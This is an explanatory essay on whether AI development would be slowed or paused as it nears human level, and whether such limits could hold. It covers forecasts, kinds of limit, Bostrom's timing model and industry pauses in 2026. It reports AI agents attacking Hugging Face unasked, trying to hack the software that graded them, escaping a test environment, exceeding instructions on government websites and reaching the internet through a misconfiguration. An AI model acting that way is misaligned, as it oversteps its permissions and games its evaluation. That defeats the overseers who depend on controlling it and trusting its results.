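# Would AI Development Be Constrained as It Nears Human Level, and Could the Constraints Hold?

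## What does it mean to constrain AI as it nears human level?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do work that otherwise takes human thought. Human-level AI could do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Nobody had built such a system by December 2026, and forecasters disagree about whether it is a year away or well over a decade away.

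People have long thought that AI progress might run away once machines reached human level. In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", a passage quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security. Many people have expected society to slow AI down before that happened, while others have expected competition to make a slowdown impossible. By 2026, some of the people building the systems, including OpenAI's chief scientist, were asking for a slowdown themselves, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

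A constraint on AI is any rule, agreement or voluntary practice that slows or stops growth in what AI systems can do. Many AI regulations don't meet this definition. A law on labeling AI-generated images, for example, doesn't slow the growth of AI capabilities. The dispute is over whether constraints would appear as AI nears human level, and whether they would hold if they did. Someone might expect a frightened public to demand constraints, but doubt that they would survive a rivalry between the United States and China.

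Both questions call for predictions, which writers on the subject often mix with recommendations. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and disputes this passage. "Infeasible" is a prediction and "undesirable" is a recommendation, and evidence for one does little to support the other. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible but has a fallback plan in case talks with China fail.

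### What makes AI systems more capable

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer adjusts through training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for doing them well, for example when a program it has written passes its tests. Developers also keep finding methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. A method that halves the compute needed for a capability helps a developer reach it as much as doubling the number of chips would.

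Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts two drivers of AI progress besides pretraining and reinforcement learning. One is letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and the other is building software around it so that it can work through many steps on its own as an agent. Neither needs a bigger training run, so a ceiling on training compute would leave both largely unaffected.

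Capability also spreads between developers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker cannot recall the copies. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain some of its ability without repeating the work behind it. Both matter for any limit that applies to only some developers.

Most of the recent alarm is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. Better models find better methods, which yield better models, and the loop may speed up even if the stock of chips stays fixed. OpenAI uses the term for any process in which AI helps speed the development of later AI, which is already happening. Anthropic reserves it for systems that can design and build their own successors with little human input, and said in June 2026 that "we are not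 there yet", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. By then Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that this showed a helpful tool rather than a great leap.

### How close AI is in December 2026

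Some of the most direct measurements come from the companies themselves. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

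OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise does not measure improved capability alone. It could understate progress if researchers have come to trust agents with harder tasks, or overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit agents.

How far AI is from human level depends on where one draws the line. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human research team in the world with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher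 bar than human level.

In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that the research milestone would be reached before 2029. The main cause of the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's simpler extrapolations, from trends such as self-reported gains in productivity, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All of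 these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they provide a baseline for judging the effect of a limit.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of METR's finding but rejects the forecasters' conclusions from it. METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research. Getting from there to expert performance in all other fields may require things that faster AI research does not supply, such as data from those fields, and METR's work does not address that step. This is a good objection to the forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but a much weaker one to the forecast for AI research itself. Tadepalli also suspects, however, that growth in computing power for experiments explains part of the speedup.

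In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep producing progress through many rounds of improvement with a fixed supply of chips and data, or whether the process would stall early. Erdil thinks the evidence so far doesn't support much confidence that it would continue.

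Recent progress supports shorter timelines, up to a point. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had predicted too little, superforecasters most of all, while AI company leaders had predicted slightly too much. But 18 months of steady improvement is weak evidence about whether a feedback loop will take off, since the loop's strongest effects would come later.

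### Kinds of limit

A halt stops the development of more capable systems, for a set time or indefinitely. Lifland, for example, proposes pausing AI research and development and using the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. A halt can also apply to only one part of development. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, wants companies to stop further algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets from theft, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

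Pacing slows the growth of capability without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up, and added that progress would still seem fast. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who eases off the accelerator when they should stop the car. Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks that making it very small requires many years.

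A waiting period is a set time when a new model may not help to build the next one. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that researchers keep working with the best model already in use during the wait, and that this model is only slightly behind. The wait also recurs with every new frontier model. For both reasons, the number of days in the rule is a poor guide to the delay it causes.

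A government could constrain AI by limiting computing power. It could restrict who may buy advanced chips, cap the operations in any one training run, or ration the computing power used for research. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, takes the third approach. From April 2027, it would limit the percentage of their compute that the largest developers could use for frontier AI research and development, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

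Approval before release is the most familiar kind of constraint because medicines already require it. A drug company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. A similar AI law would forbid a company from offering a model to the public until an agency had examined and approved it.

Blocking the release of AI models may not stop their capabilities from advancing, however. A model that cannot be sold can still write code and run experiments for the people building its successor, whereas a drug that cannot be sold does not help its maker discover the next one. If a regulator refuses to approve a model, the company could keep it in house and use it to build a better one. After three rounds of this, with the regulator refusing each model, the frontier would have advanced three generations without the public seeing anything new.

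Companies do hold models back. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos Preview, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. That decision restricted who could use the model but did not by itself limit what Anthropic could build next. This matters because internal use is valuable. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices. In response to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its headcount, to keep the agents.

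SB 27 also includes a lag that reverses the usual release rule. For a set period after a model's weights last changed, the developer could serve it to customers but could not use it to automate frontier research. A ban on release may still slow capability indirectly, by cutting off the revenue that pays for the next model, but a company with patient investors could continue without that revenue for some time.

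### When a limit holds

People who say that a limit held, or failed, may be talking about its duration, its coverage or its effect.

Duration is how long the limit stays in force. Anyone can look this up, which is probably why it gets the most attention.

Coverage is how many developers the limit binds, especially those near the frontier. Anthropic's 14-day wait binds one company. SB 27 would bind developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations). A single capable developer outside the limit can keep advancing the frontier. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced companies, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation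 of AI*).

Effect is how far the limit lowers capability compared with what would have happened without it. This has to be an estimate, because nobody can observe that alternative, but it is the measure most directly relevant to whether a limit caused any delay.

A constraint can last for years but have little effect on AI progress. Suppose capability rises by five points a year on some scale, with one point coming from growth in training compute and four from better methods. Governments then freeze training compute for five years, and every developer in the world complies.

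| End of year | Capability with no limit | Capability under the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 |

The rule has lasted its full five years with perfect coverage, and capability stands at 20. Without the rule, developers would have reached that level at the end of year four, so the delay is one year. When progress is steady, the delay equals the rule's duration multiplied by the share of progress it removes: 5 × 1/5 = 1. If compute had supplied four of the five points and methods only one, the same freeze would have caused a delay of 5 × 4/5 = 4 years.

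In practice, the rates would change. Companies barred from larger training runs could move people and money into finding better methods, which would shorten the delay. If the freeze also covered the computing power used for experiments, that search would slow too, and the delay would grow. Developers who had stockpiled chips might recover much of the lost progress soon after the freeze ended.

The value of a one-year delay also depends on when it happens. In the feedback loop that Erdil doubts and Kokotajlo expects, ten years of progress might happen in six months. A one-year delay at that speed would hold back about twenty years' worth of ordinary progress, compared with one year's worth if the delay came before the loop began.

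## Why expect constraints to arrive as AI nears human level?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumed that people would keep building better machines once they could. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) made that assumption explicit. Its argument goes from AI at least as intelligent as an average person, to AI more intelligent than anyone, to superintelligence, which would be as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

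Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. He thought it possible that "as the event draws closer, most humans will be disinclined" to build such machines, or that someone would use legal, financial or military means to prevent it. But he was not sure that prevention could work indefinitely, and thought it far from obvious that any defeater would appear.

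Chalmers did not explain why people would turn against the project as it neared success. The usual explanation is a chain of causes:

1. As AI nears human level, the public and governments can see how capable it is.
2. People who see this come to believe that AI is dangerous.
3. That belief creates the political will to limit AI.
4. A few large organizations build the most capable systems, so governments can regulate them.
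5. Therefore limits follow.

The doubts about each premise compound. Someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance. The chance that limits arrive could be higher than that, because they could also come by another route, such as local opposition to data centers. The conclusion covers only whether limits arrive, not how well they work.

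### Seeing the danger

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030. He expected that automation would first take over higher and higher-level jobs and that the idea of a runaway would become commonplace. But he thought the event that set off the runaway would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". If that is right, the public may know that AI is advancing quickly, which is enough to start a movement for limits, but not know how much time is left before the threshold.

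The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested in 2012 that regulation might need an "AGI Sputnik moment", according to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*. This would be an achievement that made the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, evident to the public and policymakers. But the United States responded to the Soviet satellite of 1957 by founding NASA and spending far more on science. A government that sees a rival's breakthrough in AI may likewise decide to speed up instead of restraining development.

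Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not count on any such moment. A fire alarm alerts people to a fire and also lets each person know that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without looking foolish. No result in AI research does this, because experts can always disagree about what the result means.

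A 2026 incident supports Yudkowsky's point. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the software grading their performance. Amodei gives the incident as one of two reasons for wanting slower progress. The other is the speed at which AI now helps build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, but he grants that the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt no one and did very little economic damage.

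In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000), an inventor known for forecasts of rapid technological change, points out that people respond to computer viruses in a fairly relaxed way because the viruses are rarely deadly. He predicts that the response to something that could kill on a large scale would be "vastly more intense". This supports the view that danger leads to action, but it also suggests that the action could come late. If AI does only minor damage until it is close to human level, the response would stay relaxed until then.

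In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) mentions polls in which a strong majority already opposes building machines smarter than humans. He sees this as a sign that ordinary people find the idea of stopping quite sensible, even though it is rare among AI researchers. But people can oppose something in a poll without giving anything up, and the same respondents may want the new cancer drugs that AI developers also promise. As AI's capabilities become easier to see, so do its benefits, and the net effect on public opinion could go either way.

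### From fear to law

Frightened governments might still decline to act. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they broadly agreed that their government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. From the American point of view, a Chinese superhuman AI would be far more dangerous than an American one. In the law review essay *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) similarly argues that giving up AI would "empower the worst nations on earth" because AI is so central to military power, and that governments should instead fund work on safe AI.

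Vinge argued instead that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it, because automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages. A law against advances in automation, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His prediction that prohibitions would fail is compatible with governments passing them. The West Point view, by contrast, counts against limits arriving at all.

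Both views assume that it is worth being first. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, questioned this in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). A country that expects its own AI to destroy it gains nothing by building that AI before a rival does. Grace also pointed out that people have declined to pursue many technologies that would have been valuable, so economic value doesn't guarantee that a technology will be built. How leaders respond depends mainly on what they believe about the danger. Leaders who think the main risk is a rival having advanced AI will hurry out of fear, while those who think the main risk is anyone having it have a reason to stop and to want others to stop too.

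Writers also disagree about whether AGI would make countries more likely to cooperate. According to LessWrong, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that the unprecedented upheaval from AGI could lead world leaders to cooperate more than usual. Mark Gubrud argued in 1997 that advanced nanotechnology would make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder, and that AGI could contribute to this. Both effects are plausible, but none of these writers had a case of near-human-level AI to test them on.

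How much people are asked to give up also matters. In 2000, Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* magazine for relinquishment, which meant abandoning certain research on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because the products might copy themselves out of control. Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected the remedy. He argued that nanotechnology, for example, comes from a trend toward smaller parts throughout technology, and that countless separate projects contribute to it. Abandoning it, he said, would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations" and would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have it to themselves.

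Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline against building physical devices that could replicate themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-replicating devices would have to fetch their replication codes from a secure central server. He said he and Joy disagreed mainly about how much to give up.

Kurzweil's objections apply fully to ending all AI research, which would be a broad relinquishment. They are weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, which would leave most uses of AI alone. But AI capabilities are hard to separate. A coding agent that writes accounting software can also write software for training a better coding agent. A narrow limit therefore has to depend on who is using the agent and for what, or on how much computing power they have, and both are harder to define than a device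 that copies itself. The exchange gives more reason to expect narrow limits than broad ones, but it leaves open whether a narrow limit would be enough.

### Who would have to obey

In 2010 it was reasonable to doubt that a government could find the people it wanted to regulate. McGinnis argued that AGI research could be done in a garage, whereas nuclear weapons need a large infrastructure. Five years later the legal scholar Matthew Scherer saw more hope for regulation because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in AI. Even so, his *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists four obstacles under the heading "Discreet, Diffuse, Discrete, and Opaque": a project may need little visible infrastructure, its contributors may live in different countries, its components may come from people who never coordinated, and outsiders may be unable to tell how the result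 works.

Frontier AI development has turned out much closer to what Scherer hoped than to McGinnis's picture of work done in a garage. Aguirre reports that the computation used in the largest training run grew by a factor of 100 million in ten years, and he cites a forecast that companies would spend over a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure within a few years. Very few organizations can pay for this, and their data centers are large buildings full of specialized chips. A law aimed only at the biggest spenders, like California's SB 27, therefore applies to few organizations.

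This concentration exists only at the frontier, though. If better methods cut the cost of reaching a given capability to a third each year, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $37 million in three years and about $4 million in five. Distillation and open-weight models can lower the cost further. A government might easily regulate the first developers of human-level AI and then find a few years later that hundreds of organizations could build it. According to LessWrong, Kaushal and Nolan pointed out in 2015 that regulation also gives a speed advantage to any project willing to evade it. The premise that governments can regulate AI is therefore probably true for a while, but that period may be short.

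### How long the warning lasts

The numbered argument leaves out timing, so its premises could all be true and the limits could still arrive too late. Goertzel and Pitt saw that full human-level AI might come soon after their Sputnik moment, while negotiating a new kind of arms control treaty would take considerably longer.

A 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, quoted by Chalmers, shows how large the mismatch could become. Yudkowsky imagined human-level AI systems that need two years to double the speed of computers. Once they run at twice the speed, the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. If negotiators spent the first three years on a treaty, the systems they had in mind at the start would be running four times as fast by the end, with another doubling six months away.

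Yudkowsky later gave up the estimate, which relied on extrapolating hardware trends, and physical limits would eventually stop the doublings. But the mismatch does not depend on his exact schedule. AI may speed up AI research without speeding up diplomacy much, since delegations must still consult their governments and legislatures must still vote.

A short warning makes unilateral and national limits more likely than treaties, which take longer. A company can stop a training run in an afternoon, and a government with the necessary powers could order several companies to stop within days. A short warning also favors limits drafted in advance.

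### The case for slowing late

Some people who opposed a slowdown a few years ago now want one, and they see no contradiction. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. Studying them to learn how to align later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

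If leaders of AI companies think delay is more useful later, they will resist early limits and become more open to them as the systems improve, which is another reason to expect limits near the threshold. But Amodei's reasoning is about technical research, and extra time in 2023 had other uses. Governments could have trained inspectors or begun talks with rivals without needing a model that could deceive anyone.

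In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) mathematically models the trade-off between developing superintelligence soon and waiting until it is safer. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but waiting for a better surgeon means living with a disease that could be fatal on any day. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also cure aging and disease, which cause many of the roughly 170,000 deaths each day. The model counts only the interests of people who are alive now.

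In its simplest form, the choice is between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old from then on, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance of universal death is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97 percent. This result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, launching would raise life expectancy only when x was below 33 percent.

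The next version allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a constant rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40, which a successful launch would cut to m₁ = 1/1,400. Expected years of life are highest if the launch comes after a wait of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

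or immediately, if this is negative. Take a starting risk of 20 percent, with safety work removing a fifth of the remaining risk each year, so that r = −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.223. The best wait is then 3.2 years, and the launch goes ahead with a risk of about 10 percent. The formula gives these waits, in years, for a range of cases:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
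|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 0 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The longest waits are justified when safety work is fairly slow. If the work is fast, it is soon finished, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

Bostrom's model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to less than 1 percent of the world's population a year. This is because Bostrom uses a constant death rate to match 40 years of remaining life, whereas real death rates start low and rise with age. At a rate of 0.8 percent, the 3.2-year wait becomes about eight years.

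Bostrom then drops the model's assumption that safety work goes equally well at any time and divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can build AGI yet, so researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over to AGI. Phase 2 starts once AGI is ready to deploy. Researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with the work, which brings what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". Safety progress is very fast for weeks or months and fast for about another year. It then returns to its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow.

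Suppose the risk is 20 percent, and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it in Phase 1 but half of it at the start of Phase 2. A one-year pause would then lower the risk to 18 percent in Phase 1, or to 10 percent at the start of Phase 2. About as many people would die of other causes during either pause. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years at the start of Phase 2. In some, it is also worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the period of faster safety progress sooner.

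Bostrom adds that if people conclude that an early pause was pointless, they may be less willing to pause later, when it would help. He also warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving while developers may not build new systems, capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ends.

The argument depends on the size of the windfall, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. Amodei's experience suggests that stronger models make safety research more productive, but it doesn't show that the research would outpace the danger. Bostrom's model also leaves out future generations. Including them could justify far longer delays, since extinction would also prevent all of their lives. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not, all things considered, endorse the view that only present people count. He also denies that the analysis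 implies any particular policy. Häggström, who wanted Amodei to slow down more, is unpersuaded by such caveats. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

The model also implies that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose from it and more to gain. So even a population that agreed completely about the risks could disagree about when to slow down.

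### The risk of waiting too long

A plan to slow down late in AI development works only if someone recognizes the right time. Vinge thought that even the researchers might not recognize it. Human level also does not have to arrive as one obvious breakthrough, since a system can be far ahead of people at mathematics but behind them at running an office.

According to the AI Futures Project's forecast from late 2026, a government that decided in December 2026 to wait until January 2028 would be accepting a roughly even chance of acting too late. Ege Erdil's forecast from the same period puts the chance below 20 percent, which is still a lot if the mistake can't be undone.

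Building a machine that surpasses human intelligence may also be impossible to undo. Jonathan Moreno, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?* that by the time this has happened, "a recall may be beside the point". He suggests that companies should have to assess the implications before they take critical steps, much as reviewers examine a clinical trial before it starts.

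Aguirre would rather stop well before the threshold, with an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train any one system. In September 2024 he suggested that about 10^25 FLOP, roughly what it took to train OpenAI's GPT-4, might mark the boundary between systems that compete with people and systems that surpass them. Developers have since passed that figure, and by December 2026 they had not built human-level AI. A limit set there would have come years early and prevented everything useful that later models have done. Aguirre could fairly reply that nobody knew this in advance, and that stopping too early does less harm than stopping too late.

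Bostrom's late pause also has a practical weakness. He finds one version relatively attractive, in which the leading developer stops and uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead. A longer pause would need competitors or governments to join in, and they would have to agree just when the prize looked closest. Besides holding back the new system's release, the leader would also have to stop using it to build a successor.

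Legislators could reduce the risk of missing the moment by passing the law early and having it take effect when a system fails a test. Bostrom models a similar scheme, in which repeated tests replace a fixed launch date and a system's chance of failing each test equals its actual risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 95 percent risk fails almost every time, so such tests soon expose the worst cases. But a single test barely distinguishes a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, because systems with those risks pass nine times in ten and eight times in ten, respectively. If the two risks were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability of the lower one only from 50 percent to 53 percent.

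## Have AI companies slowed down?

AI companies can slow down without a law, so their conduct is the most direct evidence on whether limits appear as AI nears human level. The first large public demand for a slowdown came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

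No major developer paused. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. This is weak evidence about what companies would do as AI nears human level, because the models of 2023 were far below that level and had done little serious damage.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

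A company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), illustrates this with rough numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the odds, because the rival would build it instead.

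The argument leaves out the chance that others would follow. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of success to 95 percent, and that the other companies would join with probability p if Anthropic stopped first. Stopping first is then better if 95p + 60(1 − p) > 80, which means p must be above about 57 percent. If Anthropic were no more careful than its rivals, the chance of success would be 60 percent whoever won the race, and any chance of persuading them would justify stopping. So the case against stopping first depends heavily on Anthropic being the safer developer, and every company is likely to judge itself safer than its rivals.

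In its June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors. It did not return to a unilateral promise, and said it would slow down only if other companies joined in. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also saw no immediate need to pause over advancing capabilities as long as it followed its own safeguards.

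### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have signed. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people deliberately pace "the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask any company to slow down now, and says only that society "may need the option to buy time".

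Some of the signers could delay a training run themselves. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind. They say each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

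### The summer pauses

That month OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. By the end of the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped parts of their work.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. The company then kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold while smaller training runs continued. It also paused parts of its work on its next model, Astra, but said it would eventually release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

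In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which its agents took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. It then suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios reported that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. By September 1, most of the suspended training had resumed.

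These constraints were real but narrow. The companies stopped the activities that had gone wrong, built better monitoring and stronger barriers around the test environments, and then resumed. Such pauses don't show that the companies want to slow AI development overall.

### Amodei's plan

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first immediately, without waiting for others. The second depended on the rest of the industry, and the third depended on other governments.

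The first step is to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access. They would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. The plan gives them offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but Amodei includes them because no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone has inside access to check it.

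In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government help. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. He thinks the most feasible agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and that a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be one of the hardest to reach.

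Amodei said that without China's participation, the plan could slow American companies by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them.

The other leading companies responded within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote "Dario is right". He had signed the 2023 letter but had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and later said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Neither Musk's statement nor Hassabis's committed his company to any delay, and the four leaders had not agreed on what "slow" meant.

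### What the companies did next

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites. OpenAI had also found that a research model had exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. On October 1, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models but barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

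This halt went further than a delayed release because OpenAI stopped using the models even internally. On September 28, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

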